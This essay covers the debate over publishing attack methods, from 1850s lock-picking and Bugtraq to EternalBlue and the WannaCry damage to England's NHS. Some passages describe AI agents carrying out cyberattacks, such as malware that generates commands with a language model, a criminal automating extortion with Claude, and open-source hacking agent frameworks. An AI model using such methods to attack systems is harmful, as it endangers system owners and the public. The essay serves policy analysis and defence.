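# How published attack methods spread: disclosure, accumulation and the proliferation argument

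## From a published method to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the system's owner did not permit. Security researchers, software companies, intelligence agencies and criminals all look for such flaws. When a researcher publishes one, the company that made the software can repair it and customers learn that they need to update, but attackers can read about the flaw too. Knowledge of vulnerabilities is therefore dual-use, meaning it serves both protection and attack, and security researchers have argued for decades about how much of it to make public.

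Anyone who publicly shows that an attack works has saved everyone else much of the effort, because others can copy the method, package it and keep using it. According to the proliferation argument, published methods build up into an accumulated capability, a stock of public attack methods that still work and are within reach of people who did not invent them. Critics reply that attackers would have found most of the methods anyway, or that defenders gain more from publication than attackers do. AI has made this old dispute somewhat more urgent. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described growing evidence of AI in real cyberattacks, and the methods in question now include some carried out by AI agents, which are AI models that use tools in a loop to do a task with little human direction.

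### Flaws, exploits, techniques and tools

An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a particular vulnerability. Researchers often write one simply to show that a flaw is real, and such a demonstration is usually called a proof of concept. Software makers want to receive these. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies, lists a proof of concept as part of an ideal report to a software maker. But a proof of concept may fail against most targets, according to VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits. Its scale of exploit maturity runs from no public exploit through proof of concept to "weaponized".

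An attack technique is a method of attack that works across many systems and does not depend on one vulnerability. For example, an attacker might lure employees to a fake login page to collect their passwords. An attack tool is packaged software that lets people use exploits or techniques without writing the code themselves.

The differences matter because some of these things are easier to pass on than others. An exploit is a file that anyone can copy perfectly, but it works only against machines that still have the flaw. The description of a technique is just as easy to copy, but the reader has to turn it into a working attack. That may take tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and that a written description does not convey. But a technique can last, because no single repair removes it.

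The coordination centre CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of flaws since 1988, ran into this problem with machine learning. Doctored inputs can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method, and it is unclear whom to ask for a fix. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), points out in its updated web edition that the inventors of gradient descent do not run the affected systems, and that another paper from them would not repair anything.

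Tools are the easiest of all to pass on. The person running one needs to understand neither the flaw nor the exploit.

### What a publication gives away

At a minimum, a publication shows that an attack is possible. Even that can help someone decide whether to spend months studying a product, because they know there is something to find. A more detailed publication shows which product and component are affected and what kind of mistake to look for. The most detailed ones show how to carry out the attack, often with working code. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes disclosures across this range, from warnings of a flaw somewhere in a named piece of software to reports that include a proof of concept. Some researchers withhold technical details, hoping to slow down anyone who would use them to work out an exploit before a fix is in place.

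Withholding the details of a flaw gives limited protection, because the fix itself can show an attacker where the flaw was, and users may not realise they need the update. *Security impact ratings considered harmful* (2009) describes how researchers read through published bug fixes for Linux, the open-source operating system, and within a few hours found one for a serious security flaw that nobody had labelled as such. In a few more hours they had an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, and they reported that the work needed no innovative techniques or extensive expertise. Because the fix carried no security label, one version of Linux never shipped it to its users.

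Full disclosure means publishing the details of a vulnerability at once, whether or not a fix exists. Its supporters believe that users deserve to know and that public pressure gets flaws repaired. Coordinated disclosure means telling the software's maker first and publishing after a fix or a deadline, though people disagree about how long the deadline should be. An embargo is a period during which everyone told of a vulnerability agrees to keep it secret. CISA and its partner agencies caution that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the same flaw independently (known as rediscovery). Embargoes with many participants are also more likely to leak.

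### How a method spreads

A method that ends up in wide criminal use typically goes through several stages. Someone discloses it. Other people reproduce it, and may find that the published version needs work. Someone packages it into a tool, which attackers adopt. After the maker of the affected product releases a fix, attackers keep using the tool against those who haven't installed the fix. The order can vary, and stages can merge, as when the first publication already contains a finished tool.

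*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) traces how three flaws of the 1990s went from publication to attack, using incident reports sent to CERT/CC. The clearest case is phf, a small directory-lookup program that came with two popular web servers. Jennifer Myers published a flaw in it on 5 February 1996, and advisories explaining the fix followed within weeks. The first known script that automated the attack appeared in June. Reported intrusions did not rise much until August, six months after the fix, and continued until November 1998.

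The phf script could only try to fetch the server's password file, and most of the reported intruders did only that, although the flaw allowed a good deal more. Arbaugh and colleagues took this as support for the view that people were running the script without understanding it. A flaw in BIND, software that translates internet names into numeric addresses, was exploited for a shorter time. An automated attack appeared almost two months after disclosure, and successful attacks continued for about six months. An anonymous author posted the details of a second flaw in a mail program and a script to exploit it on the same day.

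In all three cases a fix was available at least a month before the intrusions began. Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that automation, more than disclosure alone, set off the widespread intrusions, though they granted that nobody can automate an attack that hasn't been disclosed to them. They were more struck by how badly people maintained their machines. Installing existing fixes could have prevented almost all of the intrusions.

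These three flaws are probably not typical, because Arbaugh and colleagues chose the ones with the most incidents in the files, and victims reported incidents voluntarily. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) starts instead with all published flaws. It treats public exploit code as the supply of attack technology and exploitation in the wild (real attacks on systems whose owners did not authorise them) as its use, and calls the two "only loosely linked". The largest group of software makers in that study had nearly 85,000 flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026, 4.75% of these had public exploit code and 1.49% had evidence of real attacks. Even if every attacked flaw had public code, more than two thirds of the flaws with public code would have no recorded attack. The true figure for attacks is probably higher, because the catalogues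 include only attacks that somebody noticed.

Attacks can also begin before publication. Of the exploited flaws in that group, 41% were already under attack on the day they became public. Exploiting a flaw before its public disclosure is called zero-day exploitation, and exploiting it afterwards is called n-day exploitation. A flaw first known to one attacker can still be exploited more widely after disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, followed 18 such flaws through data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. After disclosure, between 183 and 85,000 more variants of malicious software exploiting them turned up each day. Some of these were surely the same exploit repackaged, but Bilge and Dumitras doubted that this could explain so large a rise. They thought it more likely that other malicious software was reusing exploits that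 had already worked.

Reproduction is the stage that has changed most since the 1990s. Turning a flaw into a working exploit used to require a skilled person and sometimes took weeks. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. According to Mosk, it can read a program's code, test guesses about where the program might fail, and return a report with a working exploit. If attackers get models of that kind, the gap between knowing where a flaw might be and knowing how to exploit it will become much narrower, and withholding the exploit will give less protection.

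### EternalBlue, 2017

EternalBlue, the best-known example, went from method to attack in less than four months. It is only a partial example, because it was a leaked NSA exploit rather than a method published by a researcher. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had obtained it along with many other tools.

The Shadow Brokers at first showed only screenshots with the code names of files. In February 2017 Microsoft cancelled its monthly release of security fixes, and on 14 March it released an update, described in *MS17-010* (Microsoft, 2017), that fixed several flaws in Windows. The worst of them could let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. Russo, a fellow at Indiana University, infers that the exploit's original owners had reacted to the leak by warning Microsoft. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published the tools themselves. Roberts (2017) reported the leak that day in *Hackers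 Warn of 'Microsoft Apocalypse' After Latest NSA Leaks*, and added late that night that Microsoft said it had already patched the flaws.

This sequence is unusually clear because the different kinds of information arrived separately. The screenshots revealed that the tools existed, the patch showed where the flaw was, and the leak supplied working code to exploit it. Mass infection followed the leak. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that even before the first famous attack, more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries were carrying one of the leaked tools. This suggests that working code mattered most. But the leak came only a month after the patch, and nobody can say what criminals working from the patch alone would have managed by the summer.

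On 12 May, the WannaCry ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) began to spread using EternalBlue. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) of its effects on the National Health Service (NHS) in England. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The NHS estimated that it had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The disruption might have been worse if a security researcher had not activated a "kill switch" that evening, which stopped WannaCry from locking further devices.

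The fix had been out for 59 days by then. NHS Digital, the service's technology arm, had sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to install it. Every infected NHS organisation was still running Windows systems that were unpatched or that Microsoft no longer supported. Most of the infected devices ran a supported version but lacked the available update.

NotPetya followed on 27 June and also used EternalBlue, according to LoginRadius' *EternalBlue*. By then WannaCry had been headline news for over six weeks, giving users ample warning to update. The White House later attributed NotPetya to the Russian military and put the damage at billions of dollars across Europe, Asia and the Americas. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, although the security firm ESET placed 80% of the damage in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian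 military operation* (2018). NotPetya also spread in other ways, so the leaked exploit did not cause all of this damage. Attackers kept using EternalBlue long after 2017.

Both sides of the disclosure debate can cite this case. Criminals and a state took up a public exploit within weeks even though a patch was available, which fits the proliferation argument. Microsoft, however, objected to secrecy. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), published two days after WannaCry struck, it blamed governments for stockpiling vulnerabilities and asked that they report flaws to the software's makers instead. If the NSA had reported this flaw when it first found it, the patch would have had a longer head start.

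EternalBlue is a poor guide to what happens after an ordinary research paper. The Shadow Brokers released an intelligence agency's finished tools, whereas a reader of a typical proof of concept has much more work to do before having a usable attack. Publishing a method does little harm if attackers would have found it within weeks, but the harm could be large if the method goes into a tool that unskilled people can run against systems that their owners will not fix for years. The general question is whether, and under what conditions, publishing a working method gives attackers lasting capability.

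## The case for holding attack methods back

The argument for restraint, in its strongest form, has six premises.

1. A demonstration removes doubt about whether an attack is feasible. In 2002 researchers proposed a new way to break AES, the US government's encryption standard, and several respected cryptographers did not believe it would work. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who covered the dispute in *CRYPTO-GRAM, October 15, 2002*, noted that nobody had shown the method breaking even a simplified cipher.
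2. Digital methods cost almost nothing to copy. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, contrast this with biological weapons, where the expense of setting up a laboratory limits abuse.
3. Nobody can undo a publication. Its author can delete the original but not other people's copies.
4. Fixes reach users slowly or never. Intruders were still exploiting the phf flaw more than two years after its fix.
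5. Methods combine, and other people improve them.
6. AI agents can carry out attacks from a written description. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, mention a research team that quickly reproduced hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information.

Because published methods are easy to copy and publication can't be reversed, the number of people who hold a method can grow but will almost never shrink. That is close to certain, but it is a weak conclusion, because having a description of an attack is not the same as being able to carry it out. Slow fixes turn the description into a lasting capability. If methods can also be combined, the accumulated collection is more useful than the same methods taken separately, and if agents can carry out what they read, people with little skill can use it too.

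The stock of working attack methods can stop growing even when fixes are slow. If researchers publish 100 usable methods a year and each works for three years, the stock levels off at 300. It keeps growing only if researchers publish faster, methods last longer, or some methods never stop working. Whether capability accumulates therefore depends partly on how long methods last, which probably differs between exploits and techniques.

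The premises about copying and irreversibility are more or less facts about digital files. The other four are empirical and vary from case to case. Someone could accept all six and still favour publication, because the case for holding a method back also depends on whether attackers would soon have got it some other way and whether publishing it helps them more than defenders. Studies of attack rates before and after disclosure can test part of this.

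### What attackers and defenders each gain

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out a framework for this comparison in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They wrote it after OpenAI had released its GPT-2 language model in stages because it feared misuse. OpenAI and its critics had both borrowed arguments from software security.

The framework's first factor on the attackers' side is what they would have known without the publication. They might discover the method themselves or get it from other attackers, and in either case publication adds little. The second factor is whether they can use what they read. Some attackers do not follow research at all. Some publications contain everything needed for an attack, while others leave the reader with a lot of expensive work. Defensive knowledge can help attackers too, since someone who knows how a detector works can evade it more easily.

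The people who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to apply the method but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the researcher releases. Working exploit code brings in people with very little expertise. An insight that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had brings in even strong attackers, who would not have found it alone.

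Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is debatable, because if rivals will publish next month regardless, holding back delays the method's release by only a month. But if every group reasons that way, every group publishes, even when all of them would have preferred that nobody did.

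Defenders also gain less from publication if they already knew the information or cannot use it. Their benefit depends on how many more people will work on a solution because of the publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it. A flawed lock has to be replaced on every door, while a website's owner can fix the site for all users at once.

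These criteria favor disclosing ordinary software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many machines install it automatically. Attackers can also find such flaws without help. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this makes a reasonable case for disclosure, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch. That makes their framework hard to use as an argument against publishing ordinary exploits. However, their account of patching is more optimistic than the history of phf or WannaCry supports.

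Flaws in physical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. By his own account, no simple and fully effective countermeasure existed short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing the method, but he had followed the usual practice in computer security, where flaws are easy to fix.

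Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that AI research is often more like the locks, because AI misuse tends to exploit people and institutions. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The weakness was that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can or would want to patch. Detecting fake voices might help, but it could require monitoring calls, and it would sometimes flag real ones. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. Grover's developers found that after their detector had filtered the fake news articles the model wrote, those that got through were harder to detect. And where the defender is a company like Facebook, its own researchers may well have had the insight already, so they learn little from publication.

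They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science, so publishing a paper could make misuse worse and still be worthwhile.

If the criteria are whether a weakness can be fixed and whether defenders can use the method themselves, the case for restraint is weakest for a bug in software that updates itself, and strongest for a technique that exploits human trust or a basic property of AI models. AI agents that break into computers fall in between. Each flaw that an agent exploits may have a patch, but patching doesn't remove the general ability to find flaws and chain them together. Defenders can, however, run the same agent against their own systems, and a faked voice has no comparable defensive use.

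### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) gave the name "information hazard" to a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. One type, the data hazard, comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Exploit code is the equivalent in computing. Another type, the idea hazard, comes from a general idea that a capable reader can develop alone. Bostrom includes in this type the bare demonstration that something is possible, which is the first premise above.

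The third type, the attention hazard, is less obvious. An adversary has many ways of doing harm and has to work out which are worth pursuing. Someone who points out an especially good one saves them that search, even if every detail was already public. A researcher who revives a forgotten technique at a big conference can therefore do harm without revealing anything new, so prior publication is only a partial defence.

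Bostrom did not think that hazards generally justify secrecy. Clumsy suppression can attract the attention it was supposed to prevent. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by his account, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. In many cases, he wrote, the best response is to act as though the hazard did not exist, because information usually does so much good. Calling a method an information hazard identifies a possible harm but not its size.

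### When any one group can publish

Suppose ten research groups discover the same method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group decides independently and has a 10% chance of misjudging this and publishing. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With N groups and an error chance of p, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

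Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, the most optimistic group decides for everyone, even though nobody is selfish or biased, and if the decision is irreversible, the others cannot correct it. Their historical example is the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine believed that nuclear secrecy was fueling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether this was a mistake.

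They recommend that each group be more reluctant to act than its own judgement suggests. In one version of the model, a group that faces the choice alone should go ahead whenever it estimates that the value of doing so is above zero. If three other groups face the same choice, it should go ahead only when its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Consulting the other groups may also help, though telling them about a dangerous method can itself be risky.

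The 65% figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. Security researchers read the same papers and go to the same conferences, so their mistakes probably overlap, which would make the true figure lower. If all ten always made the same mistakes, it would be 10%. The curse can also work in reverse when any one party can block a publication. The most pessimistic party then decides, and useful work may go unpublished.

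Research on hacking agents has many independent publishers. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 papers that each present an AI agent for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission). Half of the papers released code or included the offensive prompts, and only four reported withholding code or restricting access to it for security reasons. Although 57% acknowledged that others could misuse the work, only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse, and four explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision. One cautious group can therefore do little to keep such agents out of circulation, though these findings don't prove that any particular release was a mistake.

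### "Attacks always get better"

Cryptographers have a saying for the premise that methods build on each other: "Attacks always get better; they never get worse." In *Cryptanalysis of MD5 and SHA* (2004), Schneier called it an old saying inside the NSA but named no author. In *New Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1* (2005), he wrote that he had heard it came from inside the agency, and in *Another New AES Attack* he called it simply the cryptographer's adage. The attribution to the NSA is therefore hearsay, though the agency is a plausible source.

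Cryptography offers good evidence for holding attack methods back. Early in 2005, three Chinese cryptographers found a way to break SHA-1, a function for checking that nobody has altered a file, about 2,000 times faster than by brute force. They had built on earlier attacks against simplified versions and related functions. Schneier (2005) predicted in *Cryptanalysis of SHA-1* that others would read their work and add faster techniques. Attacks on AES improved even more. In 2000, Schneier and six colleagues published an attack on a shortened version of the cipher that needed about 2^224 steps. Later researchers cut this to 2^120 and then to 2^39, which an ordinary computer can manage. These attacks required unusual conditions and did not break the full cipher.

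The proverb fits ciphers better than software, because a cipher is a fixed piece of mathematics, while an exploit works against fewer machines as people install the fix. Schneier, who praised the Chinese team and told everyone to stop using SHA-1, did not use the saying to argue for secrecy. But Schneier (2013) later wrote in *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis* that the NSA can use everything academics publish as well as everything it discovers in secret, which fits the case for restraint. The same is true of any attacker who reads the literature without contributing to it.

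### The argument applied to AI agents

By 2025 people were applying the argument to AI agents. Adkins and colleagues wrote that hackers had shown that summer what AI could do in an attack, and that companies and then criminals had put it to regular use. In June an AI system from the company XBOW topped the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities. In July Ukraine's computer emergency team found Russian malware that used a language model to generate its commands during an attack. In August Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to automate an entire extortion operation, including deciding how much money to demand.

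The article offers no evidence that the criminals learned the method from the researchers, although the gap of only weeks makes it look that way. Both may have got access to better models at the same time, in which case holding back research papers would have changed little. Adkins and colleagues themselves write that attackers no longer need the details that researchers withhold, and they put their hopes in AI-assisted defence. Safeguards on the models may not be enough either. Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025) quoted a warning that models may enable attackers "despite strong safeguards".

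Happe and colleagues come closer to the full proliferation argument. They argue that agents have sharply lowered the skill needed for an attack and that this favours attackers in the short term, though in the long run the same technology may give more people access to good defence. They report that in July 2026 someone used an open-source agent framework, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously, which is a much more direct link between a public tool and an attack. But they also conclude from AI companies' own abuse reports that attackers mostly use models to speed up familiar work and rarely for novel attacks.

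Agent frameworks add a reason for holding back that the older argument lacked. An exploit loses value as people install the fix, but a framework can gain value without further work by its author, because users can plug in a better model. A framework that looks harmless at release may therefore become harmful later, when its author cannot recall it. Happe and colleagues cite a prototype called cochise, whose reported success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that arrived around November 2025. Happe and Cito audited 54 papers and found only two in which researchers acknowledged that better models would make their own work easier to abuse.

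Happe and colleagues conclude that developers should withhold a tool if it lowers the barrier to malicious use significantly more than it aids defence. Developers do not always draw that conclusion. *xOffense* (2025) acknowledges that the framework it presents may make attacks easier, and responds that users should obey the law and professional ethics, which criminals will not do.

### A one-time cost for a lasting fix

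The most immediate objection is that publishing a flaw leads to a permanent fix. Attackers may exploit the flaw widely for a month first, but the fix also stops anyone who was already exploiting it in secret. If they would otherwise have carried on for years, stopping them could easily justify the month of extra attacks. *Automation-Exploit* (2026) similarly argues that publishing research on hacking agents lets defenders develop countermeasures before attackers have perfected their own agents.

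Defenders of restraint can reply that the harm from publishing a method is one-time only if a fix exists and nearly everyone installs it. Otherwise, each new attacker who picks up the method adds to the harm. They can also point out that a flaw can be fixed without publishing the attack. A researcher can choose coordinated disclosure and never release working code, which secures most of the benefit with less harm. This works only if the maker acts on a private report, and supporters of full disclosure doubt that many would without public pressure.

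It is often unclear what lasting fix the public gets from the publication of an attack agent. In Happe and Cito's audit, 69% of the papers contained no advice on defending against the agent presented, and only four contained advice specific to AI attackers. Defenders may still learn from a paper without advice, but they have to work out the countermeasures themselves, while an attacker can often start from the released code.

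## The case for publishing attack methods

People argued about whether to publish attack methods long before software existed. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London's Great Exhibition and promoted his employer's lock by picking the best British ones. Kastner (2006), in *National Insecurity*, recounts that Hobbs took 25 minutes, in front of witnesses, to open a lock by Chubb, whose advertisements promised "perfect security". He then spent 51 hours over 16 days opening a lock that the Bramah firm had kept in its shop window for half a century, with a reward of 200 guineas for anyone who could open it. Bankers sent panicked letters to the newspapers. Chubb announced that it would change its locks to defeat his methods, and both firms went on to sell improved designs.

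Two years later Hobbs and Dodd, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, answered the "well-meaning persons" who feared that such demonstrations taught dishonesty. They wrote that rogues were "very keen in their profession" and had known a good deal about lock-picking long before locksmiths discussed it, so silence kept only honest customers ignorant. They compared the affair to a recent exposé of watered-down milk. Milkmen already knew how to adulterate milk, and the exposé taught buyers to look more carefully. They admitted that publicity might do some harm but expected the good to outweigh it.

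Hobbs stood to gain, since he was selling a rival lock and soon opened his own lock business in London. Price, in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, complained that Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it", at least if they had the right tools and fingers. Price added that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier, and thought it fortunate that few people knew. So Hobbs did some harm of the kind Bostrom calls an attention hazard, by making a neglected method famous. But his public demonstration also moved the makers to fix their locks, which the encyclopaedia had apparently failed to do.

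The master-key method that angered locksmiths in 2003 came from Matt Blaze of AT&T Labs. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) describes an inbox full of letters, most of which complained both that everybody already knew the method and that it was much too dangerous to publish. People also told Blaze that the trade had known about the weakness for over half a century without warning its customers. Locks that resisted the attack existed but had failed in the market because buyers didn't know why they might want one. According to *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003), the details first went quietly to locksmiths, police and security specialists, and were published once there was some evidence that they were circulating underground.

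In *Re: Master Key Copying Revealed*, Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, objected that the technique was more than a century old and that any locksmith who had taken the trade association's course knew it. This is a fair criticism of Blaze's originality, but it helps the case for publishing, because the people paying for the locks still did not know. Cohen (2003), in a reply also headed *Keep it secret, stupid!*, asked whether Blaze knew what more secure locks would cost to make. This objection is better, because if the safer lock costs more than the burglaries it prevents, well-informed customers might have kept the old one. However, they could not make that choice without knowing about the flaw.

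### Bugtraq

The same dispute arose over software flaws in the 1990s. From 1989 to 1991, system administrators had shared details of flaws on a semi-private mailing list called Zardoz, and hackers targeted its archives. The official channel was CERT/CC, which received private reports and published advisories, but Corey (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, complained that these often left readers unsure what the bug was. People running a modified version of the affected software could not tell from the advisories whether they were at risk.

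Scott Chasin started Bugtraq in November 1993 as a public list where anyone could post a flaw, whether or not the software's maker had responded. According to Synack's *From subversives to CEOs*, the full-disclosure movement that grew up around the list created public pressure on makers to fix their products. In an April 1994 exchange continued in Simmons's *Re: Pro Disclosure* (1994), one member hoped that the usual time between a bug's discovery and its widespread repair might fall "from years to months". Even in 2002, when dissatisfied Bugtraq members set up a second list called Full Disclosure, most makers had no established process for handling reports, or even an email address for receiving them.

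Supporters often used "full disclosure" more loosely than its strict meaning of immediate publication. Rauch (1999), a founder of the company that hosted Bugtraq, wrote in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* that many people told the maker first and published only after it had a chance to fix the problem. Many of the arguments below therefore support publishing eventually, and only some support publishing at once.

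### What defenders do with working code

Security staff can use a working exploit to test whether a patch really works, write rules that detect the attack on a network, adjust firewalls and improve the scanners that look for vulnerable machines (Granick, 2005, *The Price of Restricting Vulnerability Publications*). A vague warning is much less useful for these purposes. Levy (2001), who moderated Bugtraq, gives an example in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil*. Someone had written a worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine) to exploit a flaw in Microsoft's IIS web server. Nobody had published the details of the flaw, and few makers of scanners and detection systems had updated their products to look for it.

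One engineer who uses published exploit code to write a detection rule can protect thousands of customers who never see the exploit. Steven Lipner, then Microsoft's director of security, thought that the people who would use exploit code to protect themselves were probably far fewer than the people it would put at risk. He may well have been right about the numbers, but comparing them is misleading because it leaves out the customers protected by other people's work.

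Levy and Granick both rejected the compromise of giving the code only to the engineers. Granick saw no principled way to choose the recipients and thought they would have an unfair advantage over everyone else. Levy expected any large group to leak, as smaller ones had. He noted that a criminal with a business name, a post-office box and $2,500 a year could in theory join one existing alliance and get advance notice of flaws. Developers of open-source security tools could not take part, because their updates are public. These practical objections are stronger against a large, permanent group than against five firms keeping a secret for two weeks. If a small group can keep its secrets, the usefulness of working code is a reason to share it with toolmakers, but not necessarily with everyone.

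### What criminals already know

Hobbs's claim about rogues reappears in nearly every later defence of publication. Rauch wrote that attackers often have an exploit for months or years before the maker hears of the flaw, and that exploits sometimes surface after a flaw is privately reported but before it is patched. In either case, some attackers already know of the flaw that defenders are keeping secret. Rauch also cited a recently published exploit for IIS that had left millions of machines open to attack but led to relatively few attacks.

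Critics had a much better example two years later, involving the same product. The Code Red worm of 2001 exploited an IIS flaw that the security company eEye had announced in a detailed advisory, and some people blamed eEye for the worm. Levy replied that whoever wrote Code Red had adapted the earlier worm, which exploited an unpublished flaw, and had attacked the new flaw by a more sophisticated route than the one eEye described. The details had therefore probably not helped. But Levy accepted that eEye's announcement had triggered the worm's release, adding that Microsoft's own advisory might just as easily have done so. This matters for policy because, if the announcement alone was enough, withholding the technical details would not have prevented Code Red.

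Other criminals did not already know the methods. Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) reports Dan Guido's analysis of 18 exploits in the top 20 crime packs, kits criminals use to infect website visitors. Guido traced the crucial code in every exploit to a researcher's release, a security firm's blog post or a sophisticated attack built for espionage. He said the espionage groups "get by fine totally on their own".

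This counts against the claim that publication tells criminals nothing, though it does not show that they would have been helpless without it. HD Moore of the security company Rapid7 recalled that makers of such kits had competed about five years earlier to offer unique exploits, but had since stopped because they had no economic reason to build what they could get for free. Publication may therefore have saved them money more than it gave them a new ability. Others in the article argued that predictable attackers are easier to defend against, but this is true only for companies that keep up with what is public.

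### Whether publication forces fixes

The oldest complaint on the mailing lists was that secrecy suited vendors. Walmsley (1994), in *Re: full disclosure*, was replying to a contributor who said that vendors did not really support their operating systems and so preferred to keep exploits quiet. Some companies later made legal threats. Granick records that in 2002 Hewlett-Packard threatened a group of researchers under US copyright law after they released information about a flaw in one of its operating systems. On this view, publication disciplines vendors that would otherwise leave customers to bear the consequences of their mistakes. Securosis' *Research Revisited* concedes that full disclosure helps attackers but still supports the threat of it, because "many vendors would screw their customers and ignore security without it."

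If the argument is right, makers should fix a flaw sooner when they face publication than when they get the same report privately with no deadline. A fair test has to compare flaws of similar severity in similar products, since researchers may choose the worst flaws to publicise and makers may hurry to fix those anyway. It also has to count threats to publish. If a maker repairs a flaw in week five because the researcher will publish in week six, the pressure worked even though the fix came first. Such a case is evidence for setting deadlines, but not for posting an exploit on the first day.

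People also claim that public exploits make the owners of machines install existing fixes sooner, which is a different prediction and could be false even if the one about makers is true. The security firms Kenna and Cyentia have tried to measure patching around the release of exploits. But faster patching would not settle the matter, because the number of break-ins depends roughly on how long machines stay unpatched multiplied by how often attackers hit an unpatched machine:

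break-ins ≈ unpatched machine-days × attack rate per machine-day

Suppose publication cuts the average time a machine stays unpatched from 100 days to 50. Break-ins fall only if the attack rate less than doubles. If attackers were already exploiting the flaw heavily in secret, the rate may barely change, and break-ins would fall substantially. But every attack that follows publication is an extra one if nobody was exploiting the flaw before, at least until someone would have found it independently.

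### Open scrutiny and Swire's model

Another argument is that outsiders who can examine a system find design mistakes that its makers missed, and everyone learns from them. *Increased security through open source* (2008) answers "absolutely!" to the question of whether secure systems should be open source, but grants that academics do not agree. Hall, Mundahl and Park, in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, note that security researchers have spent decades opposing the idea that hiding how a system works protects it.

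The best evidence comes from encryption, where experts trust a published cipher partly because so many people have failed to break it. The evidence from ordinary software is less encouraging. Buffer overruns are a common mistake in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. Rauch believed that open discussion had slowed new exploits of them "to a trickle", but less than two years later the worm that preceded Code Red exploited one. Letting people examine a design is also different from giving them a finished exploit, so someone could want every cipher and operating system to be public and still object to posting attack code.

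In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) told the Full Disclosure list that both the computer experts' slogan, "there is no security through obscurity", and the military's, "loose lips sink ships", were often wrong. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) distinguishes four cases by how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

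| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

Disclosure makes sense in the open-source case and secrecy in the military one. When information helps both sides a lot, the defender would like to share it only with friends, but often can't.

Which case applies depends largely on whether attackers get more than one try. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft of the argument, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but anyone who sees it happen can walk around the pit and tell others where it is. Hiding therefore works best against a first attack and worst where attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each try and share what they learn. A hidden camera stays useful much longer,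 because burglars can walk past it many times without learning that it is there.

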